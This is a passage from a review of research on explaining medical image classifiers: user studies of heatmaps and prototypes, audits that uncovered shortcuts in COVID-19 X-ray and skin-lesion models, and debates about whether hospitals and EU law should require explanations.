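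When Kim and colleagues showed people Grad-CAM heatmaps for photographs the network had misclassified, people picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When asked which class the network had chosen, they were right for 53.6% of these photographs. The heatmaps helped people somewhat in predicting the network's output but didn't help them judge whether it was correct.

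The comparison between methods is less certain because Kim and colleagues simplified the prototype networks' explanations. For ProtoTree, participants saw most of the path through the tree and made the last two comparisons themselves. They understood how such a tree works, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly. But when they had to identify the first step they disagreed with, they told right predictions from wrong ones with 52.8% accuracy, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

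Participants still wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Do people see the likeness?

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how alike each prototype and its matched patch looked. These ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06) and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

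Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise these ratings because people may interpret the points on a graded scale differently. They also object that HIVE used ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes and hid the strength of each match. In their own study, they outlined only the most active area and asked people to choose between pairs of images, with the options "both" and "none". They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and related animals. These are the results for four of them:

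| Network | Prototype shows a recognisable part | Prototype and matched patch look alike | People predicted the network's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People accepted fewer than half of the matches even with the better display, so the boxes and rating scales can't explain the whole gap that HIVE found. The prototypes were often easy to recognise, but people didn't agree that the network had found the same thing in the new photograph.

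A network can be accurate even when its prototypes don't closely resemble what they match, as with the birds explained by cars. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven classes, and it was right about 88% of the time even though its matches looked very dissimilar.

The last column seems far more favourable to prototypes, but it can't be compared directly with ProtoPNet's 54.5% in HIVE because the tasks differed. HIVE asked people to find the correct class, whereas Davoodi and colleagues asked them to predict the network's choice from its ten strongest matches. Participants saw each match with its relative strength and a number for its class. If eight of a skin network's ten matches carried the number for malignant, a doctor could predict the label without looking at the pictures. The study had no control group that saw only the numbers, so we can't tell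 how much the pictures contributed.

Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten strongest matches were enough to reproduce the network's label, which left out the cases hardest to explain. With ProtoPool, ten matches reproduced only 12% of the labels for birds, and people predicted its choices poorly because each prototype can belong to several classes.

### Predicting the classifier after the explanation is gone

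Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoid this leak by removing the explanation before the test. Participants studied five images with the classifier's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for seven new images without heatmaps. They repeated this three times. One comparison group studied only the images and labels. Another saw heatmaps that marked visually striking areas and were unrelated to the classifier, in case having any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

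The 1,150 participants were divided among three tasks. In the first, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that people can't separate by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Averaged over the three tests, people predicted the label correctly this often:

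| Task | Images and labels only | Unrelated heatmap | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 62% | 59% | 66% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% | 83% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% | 54% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the wolves, and the input gradient clearly helped with the leaves. None of the six heatmap methods in the study helped with the foxes. These results are the best evidence that people can learn something true about a classifier from pictures, because the study had a plain baseline and participants had to apply what they learned to new images.

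Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where the classifier looked but not what it responded to there. Location alone is a strong clue if a heatmap highlights snow, but not if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox. The researchers used an automatic measure of visual similarity and found that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task. The explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to rule out that some other difference between them was the cause.

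Heatmaps that scored higher on the deletion test of faithfulness described earlier were not more useful. A heatmap can score well on that test and still be too complicated or vague for a person to infer a rule from it.

These results suggest that a doctor could use a heatmap to spot a classifier's reliance on a ruler more easily than its reliance on a colour or image compression, because a ruler has its own place in the photograph. However, the wolf classifier did use the background, so the study couldn't show how often a heatmap leads people to suspect a shortcut that the classifier ignores. Adebayo and colleagues found that several kinds of saliency map highlighted a tag whether or not the classifier used it.

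### Clinicians

Most participants in these experiments were online workers with no expertise in the subject. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype network with nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician. They estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the network's estimate, and finally with its prototypes and heatmaps as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the prototypes and heatmaps, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The network's own average error was 9.4 days.

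The effect varied widely between clinicians. Some did better with the explanations and others did worse, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would improve. In this study, those who improved also tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped. Average confidence rose slightly. The researchers also measured how often clinicians relied on the network when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it wasn't. This rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, again not a significant change. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

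Other studies show a similar split between the effect of the prediction and the effect of the explanation. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad heatmaps added, and the last increase was not significant. Yet the review counts this study among the 23 of 34 in which explanations improved clinical decisions. Such a count overstates the value of explanations when the comparison is with clinicians who had no model. The review also rated 60% of its 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, often because the studies involved so few clinicians.

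*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team developing a model to detect signs of cerebral palsy in infants. The team had expected to need methods such as Grad-CAM, but concluded that a graph of the model's predictions over five-second stretches worked best. This is consistent with Sixt and colleagues' study, in which the plain baseline also did well, although the team was judging whether clinicians trusted the model, not whether they understood it.

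Results for counterfactuals and prototypes are more favourable. The largest study in Ud Din and colleagues' review randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual images from GANterfactual or heatmaps from LIME or another method. The counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't experts, and the study only compared explanations with each other, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals are better than a plain display of images and outputs. Kelly and colleagues also found that GANterfactual's edits to brain scans were far larger than necessary. People may prefer large edits because they are easy to see.

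For prototypes, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) cites an experiment in which examples helped people recognize unreliable predictions better than lists of important features did. That experiment used tables and text, where a person can read what two examples have in common. Davoodi and colleagues found that people often can't see the likeness between image patches.

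The evidence from medical images is less encouraging. In a test described in *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules using a model's prediction alone, the prediction with scores for the nodule's attributes, or the prediction with both scores and prototypes. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right, but more likely to misdiagnose when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may be why they found even the wrong ones convincing. The sample was very small, but unlike HIVE, this test compared predictions with and without explanations, so it is more direct evidence that explanations can strengthen belief in a wrong label.

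Explanations don't always have this effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review that also covers systems without images, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But a clinician can reject a wrong recommendation because she knows medicine, without learning anything about the model. To test whether clinicians understand the lesion classifier, researchers would have to train it to rely on rulers in the photos, show some clinicians the explanatory images and others only the classifier's outputs, and ask both groups what it uses.

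## Can these explanations support safety checks and trust?

Unlike researchers who plant a shortcut in an experiment, a hospital doesn't know which shortcut its classifier uses. Someone has to suspect the ruler before anyone can test for it, and explanatory pictures have helped most in raising such suspicions.

### X-rays that gave away their source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published networks meant to detect the disease in chest X-rays. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, and developers often took them from different collections than X-rays of uninfected people. Joseph Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this worst-case confounding. A network can then succeed by recognising which collection an X-ray came from, without learning anything about the disease.

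DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether this had happened. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a network typical of the published ones and varied it slightly to produce hundreds of versions. The networks did worse on new datasets. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the networks may have learned some real signs of disease. But the maps also often highlighted the laterality marker, a label showing which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the positive and negative collections. Other highlighted areas included arrows drawn on the images, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee think the last two probably reflect differences in how patients were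 positioned.

Heatmaps were useful, as in the wolf and husky task, because the possible shortcut, here a marker, occupies its own part of the image. But a highlighted marker is only a reason to test further, because a heatmap can also highlight a marker that the network ignores. The drop in performance on new datasets is evidence of shortcuts that doesn't depend on the heatmaps, though it doesn't show that the marker is one of them.

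It is uncertain whether these shortcuts harmed anyone. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty networks, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

### Five skin classifiers and two dermatologists

Skin photographs are harder for heatmaps because lighting, colour and texture extend over the whole picture. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, therefore used counterfactual images. They audited five classifiers:

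- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic network, trained on the same data as the original.
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic network. A later version has approval for use in Europe.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two phone apps. The researchers extracted the networks from the apps' installation files.
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the winner of a melanoma competition. It combines 3 networks, where the original combined 90.

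Other developers declined to share their models. None of the five models tested performed satisfactorily on the only test photographs certain not to overlap with their training data.

DeGrave and colleagues made the images by adapting progressive exaggeration, the method described earlier that trains a generator to produce a requested classifier output. In the original method, the discriminator compares each edited image with real images that already receive the requested output. If photographs labelled malignant often contain hair, the generator is rewarded for adding hair, even if the classifier ignores it. In the new version, the discriminator compares the edit with real images of every kind, which removes that reward. The generator could still change two features together because they usually occur together in photographs.

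The researchers also made two edits of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant, and compared them with each other. If the generator slightly blurs everything it draws, both edits will be blurred, so people comparing them won't mistake the blur for a reason behind the classifier's decision.

Two dermatologists then judged which image in each pair looked more like a melanoma and recorded what differed. They saw each pair in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant or which classifier was involved. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new terms. The main analysis covered edits of 100 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a special magnifying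 instrument, and 92 ordinary photographs. With five classifiers, that makes 960 pairs.

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually went with the malignant label, as a dermatologist would expect, except when ModelDerm classified dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion, and some responded to irregular pigment networks, which dermatologists look for too.

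Other differences lay outside the lesion. In dermoscopic images, hair on the surrounding skin was usually associated with the benign label. Prominent skin grooves were also associated with that label for Scanoma and ModelDerm. Some classifiers scored pinker images as more benign, while others scored them as more malignant. Darker surrounding skin was associated with the malignant label, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. This could mean the classifier is biased against dark-skinned patients or sensitive to dim lighting. DeGrave and colleagues say the edits can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they consider both worrying.

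### One attribute confirmed

Pinkness was the only attribute the researchers tested independently. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula rather than a generator, then reran the classifiers. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, which matched the pattern in the counterfactual images. This is strong evidence that pinkness affects the classifiers' scores, because the change was exact and altered only colour.

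The test validates only one of the attributes that DeGrave and colleagues' analysis found, although they conclude that it validates the attributes in general. They explain that existing tools can't reliably add or remove most of the others, such as a pigment network, without changing something else. They also retrained the generator and found that the same attributes changed, so the results don't depend on a single training run. But a second generator trained on the same photographs could make the same mistake as the first.

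The colour test also shows that how often an attribute appears is a poor measure of its effect. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in up to 42% of pairs, but the colour test affected DeepDerm most, with its output falling by up to 0.17.

### Eyeliner as a sign of anaemia

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers for eight tasks and used StylEx, whose generator has style values that can be changed one at a time. The AUC in the table is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

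| Image | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 87.3% |
| Front of the eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar | 70.2% |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin (anaemia) | 79.1% |
| Retina | Sex | 93.9% |
| Retina | Smoking | 70.8% |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 77.8% |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 96.9% |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 96.1% |

For each classifier, a program changed one style value at a time and kept the values that most often moved the output by more than 0.15. It discarded values that raised the output for some images and lowered it for others. Discarding them makes the results easier to describe but could hide a feature that the classifier uses inconsistently.

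A panel of engineers, social scientists and medical specialists then watched each attribute grow and shrink in example images. The medical specialists described what seemed to be changing, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier. The dermatologists in the skin audit had worked independently and without knowing the classifier's answer, which better protects against seeing what one expects. But the broader panel could suggest social causes that a doctor might not think of.

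Some attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart, but others were not. Thicker eyeliner raised the scores for both low haemoglobin and female sex. Because anaemia is common in women of reproductive age, the panel suspected a shortcut. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected the score for abnormality, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The panel attributed this effect to staff often X-raying the sickest patients in bed with portable machines, whose images vary more in exposure.

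The panel's explanations for why an attribute affects the classifier can be wrong. A higher collarbone in the X-ray lowered the score for Black race. The panel connected collarbone height with portable X-rays, which they expected to be more common among Black patients because of higher hospitalisation rates, but that would have raised the score. They then noticed that the ratio of White to Black patients in this dataset was higher for portable images than for standard ones. This may be the right explanation, but they arrived at it after seeing the result.

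Lang and colleagues did not confirm any attribute by an independent intervention, and they say their method was not designed to assess causality. Their edits show that the classifier responds when a style value changes, but not that "eyeliner" is the right name for what changed. Someone could check the name by photographing the same people with and without eyeliner, or by painting it onto real photographs. The panel also sometimes saw a change clearly but couldn't describe it.

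### Suggesting, confirming and certifying

Both audits produced hypotheses, such as "this classifier gives pinker images lower scores". Without the edits, people might not have thought of eyeliner. A picture can be a valuable source of hypotheses even if it is often wrong, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to test.

Confirming a hypothesis requires changing the feature in a way that doesn't share the picture's weaknesses. The colour test did this, and so did Winkler and colleagues when they added scale bars to photographs of lesions. The result applies to the feature, the classifier and the kind of image tested.

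Certifying a classifier would require showing that it relies on no other shortcut, including any that nobody has named. Finding some shortcuts gives little evidence of this. An audit like the one of the skin classifiers can report a feature only if the generator can draw it, the edit includes it, and a person notices it and can describe it. If any of these conditions fails, the report omits the feature, just as it would if the classifier didn't use it. Faint compression marks, which misled the prototype networks that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, would probably go unreported because a person would miss them or be unable to describe them.

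Rare features are a further problem. Suppose a classifier reacts strongly to a surgeon's pen mark, which appears in 1% of photographs. In a random sample of 100 photographs, the chance that none contains a mark is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

If the experts notice a mark only half the time, the chance of missing it in every image rises to $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. The generator might add a pen mark to photographs without one, but it has few examples to learn from. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their audit reveals little about rare features. They mention ruler marks as a typical artefact of dermoscopic images but don't include rulers among the attributes they report. A clinic can't infer from this omission that the five classifiers ignore rulers.

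More realistic pictures don't solve the problem. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of counterfactual retinal images, reports that eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones. This makes the images plausible but not necessarily faithful. Kelly and colleagues argue that the most realistic counterfactual is not necessarily the most informative for an audit. A supplier could also use pictures to hide a fault, as Baniecki and Biecek showed with tampered prototype networks.

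Narrower guarantees are possible. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one named shortcut. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the shortcut is present. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. This is useful to know before training a classifier, but a dataset without these two shortcuts may still contain others.

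### Deepfakes and stated reasons

Two recent uses of edited images face the same limits. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, explain deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that try to tell manipulated faces from real ones. These detectors often rely on fine traces that people can't see, even when a heatmap shows where to look. Like the diffusion methods described earlier, this method uses the classifier's gradient to steer a generative model. It steers the image towards the label "real", mainly changing the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. The visible changes are supposed to show what made the detector classify the face as fake.

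These explanations may not support safety checks or trust. If the detector relied on an invisible trace, the generative model could erase it just by redrawing the face, and the analyst might wrongly attribute the detector's new output to a visible change in the mouth. She should first check what the detector outputs when the model redraws the face without any steering. Ntrougkas and colleagues only edit fake faces toward real, because adding almost any flaw would turn a real face into a fake one. Each successful edit is a fake that the detector accepts as real, so the method could also help forgers.

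The other use is to test explanations that a model gives in words. A vision-language model might cite the strings as its reason for identifying a tennis racket. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) uses an image editor to replace the strings with a solid surface and then queries the model again. The model fails if it still answers "racket" and mentions the strings. It may have misread the edited image, or its stated reason may never have depended on the image.

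An earlier version of the test, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), required the answer to change whenever the cited feature did. A model that recognises a car by its headlights and its tyres could fail unfairly, since either may be enough. The new version allows the same answer if the rest of the picture supports it and the new explanation doesn't cite what the editor removed.

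Across 300 tests and six models, the share of consistent responses ranged from 44% for Gemma3-27B to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stronger models are now available. The scores also depend on which language model judges the responses. When Ding and colleagues used a different judge, the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 61% to 53%. Their check on the edits is also loose and allows almost 30% of the pixels outside the target to change.

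A failed test is evidence that the stated reason doesn't match the model's behaviour, but a passed test means only that these edits revealed no mismatch.

### Should hospitals require explanations?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam advise against making explanations a condition for clinical use. They argue that current methods can't reliably explain the decision about an individual patient, and that thorough testing, including at other hospitals, is a more direct way to establish that a system is safe. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues, the critics of "ersatz understanding", similarly want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials if necessary.

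Rudin agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues about post-hoc explanations but wants hospitals to use interpretable models instead. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee disagree with Ghassemi's group and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use, because testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there.

Portable X-rays could be such a shortcut. Suppose that half of the patients are seriously ill, and that staff use a portable machine for 80% of these patients but only 20% of the others. A network that merely recognises portable images would be right 80% of the time in every hospital with these habits. It would also miss every seriously ill patient who was well enough to stand for a standard X-ray. Testing would reveal this only if someone compared the results for the two kinds of machine, which an explanatory picture might prompt them to do.

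The two sides therefore conflict less than they appear to. The evidence from clinicians supports Ghassemi and colleagues on individual patients, since explanations added little to the network's prediction and sometimes made wrong predictions more convincing. The audits support DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on finding faults that nobody had thought to test for. A sensible rule would require developers to use such pictures to search for shortcuts and then test what they find, without requiring them to show a picture with every diagnosis.

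This rule does not cover patients who want to contest a decision. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* recommends counterfactual explanations for appeals and eligibility decisions, because they show people what would have changed the result. It also requires that the changes be medically plausible and checked against the original model.

### What European law asks for

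Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a person the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

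The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. A classifier that diagnoses skin lesions would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it. A patient therefore probably couldn't use Article 86 to ask whether a ruler had affected her diagnosis.

Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay does not clearly apply to it. But the European Commission's proposal for the amendment also delayed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and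 Article 86 depends on that definition. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 will probably face a dispute about whether it applies yet.

EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving someone a mathematical formula is not enough. It suggested that an organisation could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. However, a diagnosis that a doctor makes with a classifier's help is usually not fully automated, so this right may not apply.

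None of these pictures would satisfy Article 86 on its own, because a picture can't show what role the system played in the decision, such as whether an official could overrule it. A synthesised class image isn't about the person's case, and with a heatmap or prototype the person still has to guess which property mattered. A counterfactual image comes closest to showing a main element of the decision. The organisation would still have to say in words which feature mattered, and it should first test this by changing only that feature and rerunning the classifier.
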